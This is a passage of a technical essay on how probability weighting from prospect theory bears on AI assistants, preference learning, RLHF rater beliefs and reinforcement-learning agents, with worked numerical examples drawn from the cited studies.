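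These results differ from those of 1974, perhaps partly because of the procedure. A person who has just endorsed a rule, and then sees on a screen that she has broken it, may change her choice to avoid looking foolish. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of such experiments since 2010, and describes the approaches so far as involving some "education" or "preaching". A fairer test would also show people a good argument for keeping their original choices and ask them again a month later.

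Even if the revisions are sincere, they don't fully settle what people value. Take the person who chose the sure 23 dollars over an 80% chance of 30, and then the 16% chance of 30 over the 20% chance of 23. She can become consistent by taking the larger prize both times or the smaller prize both times. Taking the larger prize implies that 23 dollars is worth less than 80% as much to her as 30, and taking the smaller one implies that it is worth more. The axiom requires only that she choose one or the other. An assistant that uses true probabilities on her behalf still has to find out which, and the answer could change what it does in many other decisions. It also can't assume that someone who accepts the axioms would turn down the ticket, since she may need exactly 1,000 dollars.

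Pointing out a conflict also seems to change people's minds more than giving them a number does. Oprea cites three studies in which showing people statistics such as the average payout made little difference to how they valued gambles, and Tversky and Kahneman's students still made distorted choices with the average on the screen throughout. So an assistant that adds "this ticket is worth 10 dollars on average" to its answer may not change many minds.

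### Judging a choice by its results

In all of these revision experiments, people reconsider a choice before they have seen its results. Experience can change preferences too. Oprea cites work in which probability weighting fades as people make repeated decisions. They may be learning to choose better, or they may have seen few rare events and begun to neglect them, as people who learn the odds by sampling often do.

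Financial advisers already base recommendations on clients' attitudes to risk. Kimball (2020), in a blog post also called *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, notes that they typically measure only how a client ranks against other people, for example from cautious to adventurous. To work out how much she should hold in shares, they would need a number for how much risk she will accept for a given return. If they took that number from her first, unconsidered choices, it could reflect any mistakes in those choices.

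Asking clients afterwards how happy they are won't settle the matter, because most of them will judge a rare gamble without having seen the rare outcome. Suppose the ticket pays 10,000 dollars instead of 1,000. It is now worth 100 dollars on average, and an adviser who uses true probabilities will choose it over 40 dollars for anyone who values money linearly. Ninety-nine clients in a hundred will get nothing, and may well wish they had the 40. The same happens with insurance, where 99 in 100 will have paid for cover they didn't need. If a developer trained an assistant on these clients' answers and counted each client equally, the assistant would learn to ignore rare events.

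The payout also leaves out how people feel before they know the result. Someone may enjoy a week of hoping to win the lottery, or sleep better because she is insured. If she values those feelings for themselves, they belong in the utility of the lottery ticket or the insurance policy, and an assistant using true probabilities should count them. They are easy to miss in a survey she fills in after losing.

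An experiment on this question would therefore need each person to make many decisions and to give judgements at more than one time. Researchers could first estimate each participant's value function and weighting function. One automated adviser would then choose for her using the true probabilities, and another using her own decision weights, with the same value function in both. The advisers would disagree only on certain gambles. For someone with the median weights from 1992 and a linear value function, a 10% chance of 25 dollars is worth 4.66 dollars and a 90% chance of 25 dollars is worth about 18. If the alternative to the first gamble were a sure 4 dollars and the alternative to the second were a sure 20, the true-probability adviser would take the 4 dollars and the 90% gamble, while the other would take the 10% gamble and the 20 dollars.

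After 20 decisions of each type, the true-probability adviser would have earned an average of $530, and the perceived-probability adviser $450. If the draws are independent, about 96% of participants would see the true-probability adviser finish ahead. The researchers should add a third adviser that ignores outcomes with a chance of 10% or less, and include some long shots that are good value. If participants rated the third adviser highest after a few draws, their ratings would reflect luck.

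Participants would choose an adviser three times: when they first saw the recommendations, after learning how each adviser worked, and after seeing the results. They would not know which adviser was which when making the first and last choices. A sample of about 780 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 split between the two main advisers. If people first preferred the adviser that shared their distortions, but switched once they understood it and did not switch back after seeing 40 results, that would be strong evidence that they want true probabilities used on their behalf. If they understood it and kept it even as it fell 80 dollars behind, the case for treating the distortion as a taste would be much stronger than it is now.

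## Learning what people value from distorted choices

An adviser that uses true probabilities still has to learn what its client values, and often the best evidence is choices in which she gave outcomes more or less weight than their true probabilities.

### What one price implies

Suppose a person says that a 1% chance of 1,000 dollars is worth exactly as much to her as a sure 55 dollars. She values money linearly and gives the 1% chance the 1992 decision weight of 0.055. A program that has to learn her utility function knows neither fact. It assumes that she follows expected utility theory and looks for a power function, u(x) = x^a, that fits her answer:

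55^a = 0.01 × 1,000^a

The solution is a = ln(100) / ln(1,000/55), or about 1.59. An exponent above 1 means that each further dollar is worth more than the last, so the program infers that she especially likes large sums. It then calculates what other chances of winning 1,000 dollars should be worth to her.

| Chance of 1,000 dollars | Program's price | Price she would pay | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
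| 1% | 55 | 55 | 10 |
| 10% | 235 | 186 | 100 |
| 50% | 646 | 421 | 500 |
| 90% | 936 | 712 | 900 |

The program would turn down a sure 600 dollars for a coin flip that it prices at 646 dollars. She would pay only 421 dollars for the flip, and an adviser that knew she valued money linearly and used the true probability of 50% would pay at most 500 dollars. The program's choice is therefore wrong whether AI objectives should use perceived probabilities or true ones.

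The program used true probabilities throughout, but it would still pay up to 55 dollars for the ticket because its utility function now contains the distortion. A developer therefore can't remove the distortion just by using true probabilities in the final calculation.

Asking her about other gambles doesn't fix the program's assumption. Her price for the coin flip implies an exponent of 0.80, and her price for the 90% chance implies 0.31. She looks fond of risk, mildly cautious or extremely cautious depending on the question. A program that fits one exponent to all her answers will choose an intermediate value and treat the differences as noise.

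A learner that includes the weighting function recovers an exponent of 1, since 55 is 0.055 × 1,000. It can then use the true probabilities instead of the decision weights to value the ticket at 10 dollars and the coin flip at 500.

### Corrections in medicine and robotics

Decision analysts faced this problem in medicine long before AI developers did. To measure how good life with a chronic illness is, they ask a patient to compare it with a gamble between full health and death. If she is indifferent when the chance of full health is 90%, expected utility theory assigns life with the illness a utility of 0.90, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

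Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed reading such answers through prospect theory and then advising patients with expected utility. The formula for this question treats life with the illness as the reference point, so full health is a gain and death is a loss:

utility = w(p) for gains / (w(p) for gains + 2.25 × w(1 − p) for losses)

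With the 1992 parameters, a 90% chance of the gain has a weight of 0.71 and a 10% chance of the loss has a weight of 0.17. The corrected utility is 0.65. Suppose an operation offers a 75% chance of full health and otherwise kills the patient. An analyst who uses the uncorrected 0.90 will advise against it, and one who uses 0.65 will recommend it.

Most of that change comes from loss aversion. Correcting for probability weighting alone would lower the utility only to 0.81, and the operation would still look like a bad idea. If the patient's special aversion to losing the life she has is a value she holds on reflection, the full correction leads to an operation she has good reason to refuse. Bleichrodt and his co-authors preferred to resolve inconsistencies by talking them through with the person, and offered their formulas for when that isn't possible. In their experiment, the corrections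 removed the discrepancy between two standard ways of measuring utility.

The corrections worked better for some types of question than for others. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) asked 65 economics students five kinds of health question. Prospect theory improved on expected utility when a question compared a sure outcome with a gamble, but not when it compared two gambles. The researchers suggest that their students may have overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do. Analysts may therefore be able to avoid much of the distortion, without estimating anyone's weighting function, by asking people to compare two gambles.

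*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) used prospect theory to predict people's choices when working with a robot. A person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21 points. In the laboratory study, ten people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot's model predicted that they would pursue the higher average, it kept reaching for the cups they wanted. When the robot used a prospect-theory model instead, it got in the way less and the pair finished sooner.

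This is good evidence that a robot should allow for caution, but weak evidence for probability weighting. In the rival model, utility was linear in points, but lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.97 is enough to make expected utility theory predict that people choose the stable tower. The median parameters from 1992 predict the unstable one, because they overweight the 20% chance of success, so a robot that used them would have reached for the wrong cups. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the parameters to people's choices in the task.

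### Preference learning with a weighting function

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the Bradley–Terry formula of ordinary RLHF but replace each reward with a prospect-theory value. The options in their experiment were a robot's possible movements through a crowd, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each movement 50 times and recorded five features of each result, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and collisions. The learner had to use comparisons between movements to work out how much each feature mattered.

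All the users were simulated. One followed expected utility theory, another had the parameter values from 1992, and a third had stronger distortions. The standard learner did best with the first user, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters only made learning less efficient. The prospect-theory learner did substantially better with the other two. Its errors kept shrinking as it saw more comparisons, while the standard learner's errors stayed higher. Tung and colleagues present these results as curves averaged over five runs, without a table of numbers.

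The prospect-theory learner had an easy task in one respect, because its model had the same form as the users it was learning from. Its success shows that a learner can estimate the parameters when the model is right. Tung and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the model is right for people watching robots.

Tung and colleagues also measured error by comparing the value of the movement the learner chose with the value of the one the simulated user would have chosen. A learner can therefore score well by reproducing the user's distorted choices, but an adviser that uses true probabilities needs to have recovered her values. One could test for this by combining the learned feature weights with the true probabilities and comparing the resulting choices with those of an adviser given the correct feature weights. Tung and colleagues argue that their learner can separate values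 from attitudes to risk, but they don't report how close its feature weights came to the correct ones.

The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare accidents. With 50 simulations per movement, the lowest nonzero frequency is 2%, and a collision with a true chance of 1% would be absent from all 50 about 60% of the time. The simulated users applied the 1992 parameters to a different weighting formula. This formula gives a 2% chance of a loss a weight of 0.077, compared with 0.062 under the original, so even the user modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's students distorts such risks more than the students did.

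### What raters believe about the system

Tung and colleagues' simulated users know every possible outcome of a movement. A human rater usually sees only one clip or one answer and has to guess what the system would do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) that this guess affects her ratings.

Their example is a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. Suppose that getting past the cliff is worth 1, falling off is worth −1 and the long road is worth 0. A rater who thinks the trained car will fall 10% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it. If the car will really fall 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2, but her preference still trains the car to take it. Her values are fine, but she is wrong about how often the car will fall.

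Dandekar and colleagues build this into the Bradley–Terry formula. In their version, the rater compares how good each action would be if the system then behaved as she imagines. They also prove a limit on the damage from one misjudged action:

loss in average return ≤ δ / (1 − d)

δ is the gap between what she thinks the action is worth and what it would be worth under the ideal belief, and the discount factor d is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Her misjudgement changes the system's behaviour only if it makes a worse action look better than the best one, which can happen only if the true difference between them is at most δ. Each such choice therefore loses at most δ, and the total discounted loss is at most δ / (1 − d). With d = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can lead to a loss of up to 10 points.

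The proof assumes noise-free ratings and a system that treats every situation separately, which a neural network does not do. Dandekar and colleagues give the same limit for several misjudged actions, using the largest gap. That limit looks too low by a factor of two, because a rater can overrate the worse action by δ while underrating the better one by δ, so each choice can lose up to 2δ.

A test of the idea used simulated raters and an agent crossing a small grid with two cliffs. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and the raters assumed a value for that fraction that could be wrong. The table gives the agent's average return after training.

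| Random moves assumed by rater | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent that made random moves 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfection did better than accurate ones. Raters who expected mistakes from the perfect agent lowered its result by 4.4 to 6.2 points, while raters who expected perfection from the worst agent lowered its result by only 1.1.

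Dandekar and colleagues then tried to change people's beliefs. Some participants watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

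Dandekar and colleagues kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, in order to remove careless responses. But the videos may also have changed which answers people felt sure of. Someone who has just watched a crash might be more confident when she picks the cautious drive, so part of the effect could come from the filter.

Dandekar and colleagues' ideal is for raters to hold whatever belief about the system leads training on the given comparisons to produce the best system that such training can achieve. If the ratings are unlimited and free of noise, and the system can carry out any behaviour, raters should assume that it will act perfectly. Otherwise they should allow for its limits. Nobody can calculate the ideal belief in advance, so the practical advice is to tell raters about the system's known weaknesses and show them representative samples of its current behaviour.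 Developers who showed only its successes would be manipulating the ratings.

Most raters shown representative samples would never see a rare failure, so developers would also have to state the failure rate.

Developers could also leave the rater's beliefs alone and interpret her feedback differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating her feedback as a judgment of what she believes the system did. If she praises a coding assistant because she wrongly thinks it ran the tests, the developer should count that as praise for running tests. Finding out what she believed is difficult, and the paper concedes that modeling her beliefs precisely isn't realistic.

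### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

All these corrections start from an assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data makes this assumption unnecessary. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

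Take the person who prefers the 1,000-dollar ticket to a sure 40 dollars. Here are four explanations of everything she does:

| What she values | How she chooses | What an assistant should pick for her |
|---|---|---|
| Having more dollars | Overweights small chances, as in 1992 | The 40 dollars |
| Making exactly the choices she makes | Picks what she values most | The ticket |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed rule | Either |
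| Having fewer dollars | Weights chances as in the first row, then picks what she values least | The ticket, since it pays less on average |

The last three are absurd, but they predict the same choices as the first, including choices nobody has observed yet, so more observation can't rule them out. The problem is general, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. An assistant that makes no further assumptions also has no safe option. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

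When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A full explanation has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The explanations in the second and third rows need only a few more lines than that program. The fourth only adds two minus signs to the first. So we can't use simplicity to decide whether she wants money or wants to be rid of it.

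A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give an informal argument for this. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since the sensible account could be very short in a language designed to make it so.

Beliefs cause the same problem. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he is ahead. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she had calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but we would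 still have to know what the variables in the code stood for.

People work out what their friends want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions because observation can't supply them. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on learning values, but a developer who treats probability weighting as a bias is making a judgement that she couldn't derive from any amount of choice data.

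### Data and assumptions that help

Economists have dealt with a milder version of this problem for decades. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) calculate that with ten situations and three possible actions in each, a person's behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, while her rewards, beliefs and patience involve 321 unknowns. Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That is reasonable for some decisions, but a similar assumption led the program to an exponent of 1.59.

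An observer who already knows what someone wants can instead infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could use where players aimed their serves to infer how they thought each direction affected their chances.

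Stating the odds removes another unknown, the true chance of winning. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees which slot machines a person plays but not the payouts. If the player counts a fifth of her losses as wins, she will treat a machine that pays half the time exactly as an accurate player would treat one that pays 60% of the time. They prove that the observer can't tell these two cases apart, however long he watches. The proof depends on the observer not knowing how often the machine really pays.

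They also show that the observer can sometimes expose a bias by interfering. Suppose the observer makes a machine the player is confident in lose many times in a row. An accurate player eventually leaves, while one with strong confirmation bias keeps playing because she discounts evidence against what she already believes. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on the player's beliefs. If she overlooks some of her wins but sees every loss correctly, she responds to a run of losses as an unbiased player would, so the test doesn't reveal her bias. An assistant would also need a strong justification for deliberately making its user lose.

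Varying the stated odds separates some explanations that a single answer can't. The person who values the 1% ticket at 55 dollars might be distorting the probability, or she might really have an exponent of 1.59. She would value a coin flip at 421 dollars in the first case and 646 dollars in the second.

But even a complete set of prices for tickets with a single prize is not enough to separate a person's utility from her decision weights. Suppose another person's utility is the square of the money, and each of her decision weights is the square of the 1992 weight. Her price for the ticket is also 55 dollars, because 55² equals 0.055² × 1,000², apart from rounding. The squares cancel for every prize and probability, so the two people give the same price for every such ticket. At the true probability, however, the ticket is worth 10 dollars to the first person and 100 to the second, so an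 adviser that uses true probabilities should take the sure 40 dollars for the first and the ticket for the second.

A developer could tell the two people apart by offering a gamble with two prizes. For a coin flip between 500 and 1,000 dollars, the first person would pay 710 dollars and the second 619. The developer could also rule out the second person by insisting on the exact 1992 formula, but that conclusion would come from the formula rather than the data.

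Random error in people's answers is less of an obstacle. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that infers a simulated agent's attitude to risk by questioning it repeatedly. Even when only 60% of the agent's answers matched its preferences, the program could provisionally identify the attitude after about 100 questions. In some tests, the agent's true attitude wasn't on the program's list of candidates, and the program chose a similar one.

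*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) states that, with enough data and an accurate model of how choices arise, one can estimate the model's parameters up to some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns the case where one has no such model. A developer who assumes prospect theory and asks well-chosen questions can measure a person's weighting function quite well, but she can't learn from those measurements whether the person would want an assistant to correct for that weighting.

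Asking the person comes closest to answering that. But the revised choices people make after seeing a conflict, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, are also behaviour, and could be explained as obedience to the experimenter. They are evidence about people's values only if we assume that people choose better after reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on people's own assessments, because these can shift with the order of the questions or with an argument someone has just heard. Still, assuming that reflection improves choices seems much safer than taking every choice at face value.

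## What an agent does when it acts on distorted probabilities

Suppose a developer measures a client's weighting function and builds an agent that uses it to make choices. A single choice shows little about the effects of the weighting, because anyone can give up 40 dollars for a ticket and lose. The effects become clear when the agent makes many choices, or one choice that unfolds over time.

### A hundred tickets

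Suppose the agent can choose a hundred times between 40 dollars and a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 dollars. If value is linear in dollars and the agent judges each offer separately, each ticket is worth 55 dollars to it, so it takes all hundred. It gives up 4,000 dollars for winnings that average 1,000 dollars. It needs at least five wins to come out ahead, which has a probability of about 0.3%, and it has a 37% chance of winning nothing.

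If the same agent treats the hundred rounds as one gamble, the cumulative formula applies the weighting function to the chance of winning at least once, at least twice, and so on.

| Number of wins | Chance of at least that many | The same chance after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.030 |

Each row adds 1,000 dollars times its weighted chance, and the possibility of six or more wins adds another 14 dollars. The hundred tickets together are worth about 1,080 dollars to the agent, close to their true average, so it takes the 4,000 dollars instead. Only the grouping has changed, since the agent's values, its weighting function and the odds are the same as before.

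The agent still values long shots, though. If it has to decide in advance how many of the hundred rounds to spend on tickets, it chooses one. One ticket is worth 55 dollars to it and costs 40. Two are worth 84 and cost 80, a smaller surplus, and three are worth less than they cost.

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A coupon buys either a 95% chance of 20 euros or a riskier bet that wins 50 euros 51% of the time and loses 5 euros 44% of the time. The riskier bet has the higher average, 23.30 euros against 19, but the safer one has the higher value under prospect theory. Someone with two coupons who maximises the average takes the riskier bet twice, while the best plan under prospect theory is to take one of each.

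### Plans that change as chance unfolds

The agent that planned to buy one ticket may buy more. Suppose it buys the ticket in the first round and loses. It then has 99 rounds left, and if it treats those as a single gamble, the best plan is again to buy one ticket. If it always buys the planned ticket straight away and then replans, it ends up with a hundred tickets after all.

An agent that acts on distorted probabilities can make a plan, learn nothing it hadn't allowed for, and abandon the plan anyway. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. An expected-utility agent keeps to its plan because, when some possibilities drop out, the probabilities of all the remaining outcomes grow by the same factor, so the option it had planned to take is still the best. Decision weights don't grow in proportion, so the ranking of options can change.

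Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, modeled how this affects a gambler. A casino offers him up to five fair bets, each to win or lose 10 dollars, and he can leave after any of them. When he arrives, his chance of winning all five is 1 in 32, but the weighting function roughly triples it (with gamma at 0.65, the value Barberis uses for both gains and losses), so he plans to keep playing if he is winning. If he wins the first four, his chance of winning the fifth is one half, which the function reduces to 0.44. The last bet no longer looks attractive, so he goes home with 40 dollars.

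The reverse happens when he loses. At the start, a large loss is unlikely, so he overweights it and plans to leave early. Once he is behind, the large loss is no longer so unlikely, so he stays.

Barberis computed the best plan for 8,000 combinations of gamma, loss aversion and the curvature of the value function. A naive gambler, meaning one who doesn't foresee that he will change his mind, enters the casino for 1,813 of them. In 1,021 of those cases he plans to stay longer when winning than when losing, and in every one he does roughly the opposite. A gambler who foresees the change but can't commit to his plan enters for only 753 combinations. One who can, for instance by leaving his bank card at home, enters for the same 1,813 as the naive gambler and sticks to his plan.

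These counts cover a grid of parameter values, so they don't measure what share of real gamblers behave this way. With the median parameters from 1992, the naive gambler refuses a five-round casino but enters one that offers at least 26 rounds. The bets are fair, so changing his mind costs him no money on average. When Barberis cut the chance of winning each bet to 46%, the naive gambler stayed longer than the committed one for most parameter values, and so lost more.

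### Gamblers who never stop

*Until the Bitter End* (Ebert and Strack, 2015) proves the more extreme result that a naive prospect-theory gambler who can always find a suitable bet never stops gambling, even when the odds are against him. If his wealth drifts downwards, he plays until he is bankrupt.

The proof builds a plan that always looks better than leaving. Suppose the gambler decides to stop as soon as he is 1 dollar down or 99 dollars up. In a fair game he reaches the higher limit 1% of the time. With the median parameters from 1992, the possible gain contributes 0.055 × 99^0.88, or about 3.2, and the possible loss takes away about 2.1, so he plays, though he will almost certainly lose the dollar. If he then measures gains and losses from his new wealth, the same plan looks just as good. Even if the chance of reaching the higher limit is only 0.6%, so that he loses 40 cents on average,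 he still prefers to play.

The theorem has three main conditions. The gambler must be naive. Small bets with a low chance of a comparatively large gain must always be available, although he can construct them himself by choosing when to stop. And probability weighting must be strong enough to overcome loss aversion. For gains, this means that some probability p satisfies

w(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp)

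where λ is the loss-aversion factor, and a matching condition must hold for losses. At p = 0.01 and λ = 2.25, the right-hand side is 0.022, well below the weight of 0.055. The weighting function from 1992 meets the condition for chances of up to 7.2%. The reference point can be anywhere, and it can move.

Barberis's gambler sometimes stops because his casino offers only even bets and closes after five rounds. Near closing time, he can no longer combine these bets into a long shot. Ebert and Strack show that if the casino offers bets on single roulette numbers, a gambler with the 1992 parameters keeps playing until it closes. They also mention large, even bets as a case where the theorem may not apply.

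*Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) shows that a naive gambler may also stop voluntarily if he can leave part of the decision to chance.

Ebert and Strack regard never stopping as unrealistic and count it against the theory's account of naive people. That is reasonable, since most gamblers do eventually stop. But people may stop because they get tired, run short of time or notice that they keep losing, whereas a program that maximises the theory's formula would keep gambling for as long as the formula implied it should.

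### Learning to maximise a distorted return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as possible. Most methods rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the next reward plus the average value of the situation that follows. The agent can therefore solve a long problem one step at a time, working backwards from the end.

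This method fails under probability weighting. Suppose the 1% ticket has to win two draws, each with a 10% chance. Averages can be taken one draw at a time, because 10% of 10% is 1%. But the weight of a 10% chance is 0.186, and 0.186 squared is only 0.035, while the weight of a 1% chance is 0.055. An agent that applies the weighting function at each draw therefore values the ticket at 35 dollars and takes the 40 dollars instead, while an agent that applies it once, to the final outcome, values the ticket at 55 dollars and plays.

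Some researchers keep the step-by-step method by weighting the probabilities at every step, which Brihaye and colleagues call a "nested" formulation. But the agent's choice then depends on how many draws it takes to reveal the result, even when the final odds are the same. Weighting only the probabilities of final outcomes avoids this, but then the Bellman equation no longer holds.

In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) took the second route and were the first to combine the two fields. They identified two difficulties. The algorithm has to estimate the whole distribution of total reward instead of just its average, and the best policy may have to be randomized.

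An agent that distorts probabilities can gain by choosing at random. Suppose it takes the ticket with 90% probability and the 40 dollars otherwise. It now has a 0.9% chance of 1,000 dollars and a 10% chance of 40. It overweights both probabilities, so it values the mixture at 57.80 dollars, more than either the ticket (55.30) or the cash (40). An expected-utility agent never gains by mixing, because it values a mixture at the average of its parts. The distorted agent also has a reason to ignore the random draw, because if the draw lands on the 40 dollars, the agent still values the ticket at 55.30.

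Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy may need randomness even when value is linear, so this need comes from the weighting function. They also show that the agent may need to remember how much reward it has already collected. For example, a gambler's best move can depend on whether he is ahead, even if the bet is the same. Besides this running total, the agent only needs to know the current situation and the time.

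The algorithm from 2015 changes all the policy's parameters slightly at random, estimates the effect on the objective, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that seems to improve it. This becomes inefficient when there are many parameters. Lepel and Barakat derive a more direct method, which runs the policy many times, ranks the runs by total reward, and uses each run's rank to determine how strongly to encourage the actions that led to it. In simulations on grids of up to 9 by 9 squares, it handled increases in grid size better than the older method.

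Lepel and Barakat's guarantees are limited in two ways. First, the algorithm approaches a policy that small changes don't noticeably improve, but it may not be the best policy. Second, the proofs exclude the original 1992 function because its slope becomes infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. They suggest trimming and rescaling the function at both ends, but this changes how it weights rare events. Trimming it by 0.01 at each end lowers the weight of a 1% chance from 0.055 to 0.030. The agent then takes the 40 dollars, so a technical adjustment can change the choice that the weighting function was meant to reproduce.

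Brihaye and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a complete description of the problem and computes the best achievable prospect-theory value to any chosen precision, without sampling. This can take exponential time, but evaluating a fixed policy takes only polynomial time.

Lepel and Barakat trained one prospect-theory agent to choose between a sure 2 points and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and another to choose between the corresponding losses. The first took the sure gain and the second gambled, as people tend to do, and each gave up half a point per round on average. Lepel and Barakat rightly present this as a success at modelling human behaviour. But it isn't clear evidence about probability weighting, because their value function, with an exponent of 0.6, produces both choices without any weighting.

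### Games against expected-utility agents

An agent that does worse on average against chance might still do well against an opponent. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated seven two-player games between three kinds of agent, with no human participants. The "AI" learned to maximise its average reward. The "learning human" also learned from experience, but chose using the 1992 formula and a reference point that shifted as it played. The "aware human" knew all the payoffs and assumed that its opponent would make the best reply to whatever it did.

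Neither the AI nor the learning human was better overall. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, the learning human earned more than the AI when neither remembered earlier rounds. When they remembered the last two rounds, some players' choices became very lopsided, but the rewards stayed roughly even. The learning human did worse in Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. It never earned more than an opponent of a different kind, and in some versions, about a tenth of the time it chose an action that earned it almost nothing.

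The most dramatic failure was in Chicken, where each player can swerve or drive straight. Two "aware human" agents crashed in every round, losing 10 points each, because each assumed that if it drove straight, the other would swerve. Two expected-utility agents with the same assumption would crash too, so prospect theory isn't to blame, and these agents didn't use probability weighting.

The learning human used the weighting function together with loss aversion and a moving reference point. Waldner and colleagues didn't test a version without the weighting, so we can't tell from their results what it contributed. The prospect-theory formula changed few of the learning human's choices in most of the games, but it changed almost half of them in some versions of a game designed to cause trouble for players who use that formula.

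### Commitment and wider grouping

A defender of perceived probabilities can reply that most of these failures come from replanning. Software can commit to a plan more easily than a gambler can. A developer could have the agent choose a complete plan at the start, including what to do after each win or loss, and prevent it from recalculating. The agent with a hundred rounds would then buy its one ticket and end up, on average, only 30 dollars worse off than if it had never bought any.

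Wider grouping can also lead the agent to accept good bets. Barberis mentions that people sometimes refuse a single even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, but accept several such bets. With the median parameters from 1992, an agent refuses a single play, even though it would gain 50 dollars on average. It accepts two plays together because the chance of an overall loss falls from a half to a quarter.

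I think commitment is a good answer to dynamic inconsistency, but it leaves open what counts as the whole plan. Over a hundred days, an agent that makes a new plan every morning buys a hundred tickets, while an agent that plans for the whole period buys one. Prospect theory has no rule for choosing between them. The more independent gambles an agent groups together, the closer their combined value comes to the true average, so a developer who answers the objection with very wide grouping gives up most of the distortion. This doesn't apply to a single large risk that has no other gambles to group it with.

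### Caution about rare disasters

Another defence is that overweighting small probabilities makes an agent careful. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026), which develops learning algorithms with a prospect-theory objective, presents the theory's penalty on hidden disasters and its valuing of rare large gains as advantages. For safety, valuing rare gains this way is a drawback, because an agent that gives up too much to avoid a 1% chance of disaster will also give up too much for a 1% chance of a large gain.

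An agent can be cautious without distorting probabilities. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied agents that use true probabilities and value every point equally, but can't continue after reaching zero. In one case, the agent could gain 1 point for certain or take a gamble with a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30. The gamble gains 5.1 points on average, but the best policy is to refuse it whenever a loss would take the agent to zero. The agent is cautious because it would lose all its future gains, and it becomes less cautious once it is far enough from zero.

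The same agents became reckless when every option led to ruin and the safe action only slowed it. Near zero, their best policy was to gamble, because a win would postpone ruin. Using true probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee caution. Increasing the penalty for ruin wouldn't help, because these agents can't escape it, and a larger penalty makes postponing it more attractive. A developer who wants to prevent these gambles has to forbid them or penalise the gambling itself.

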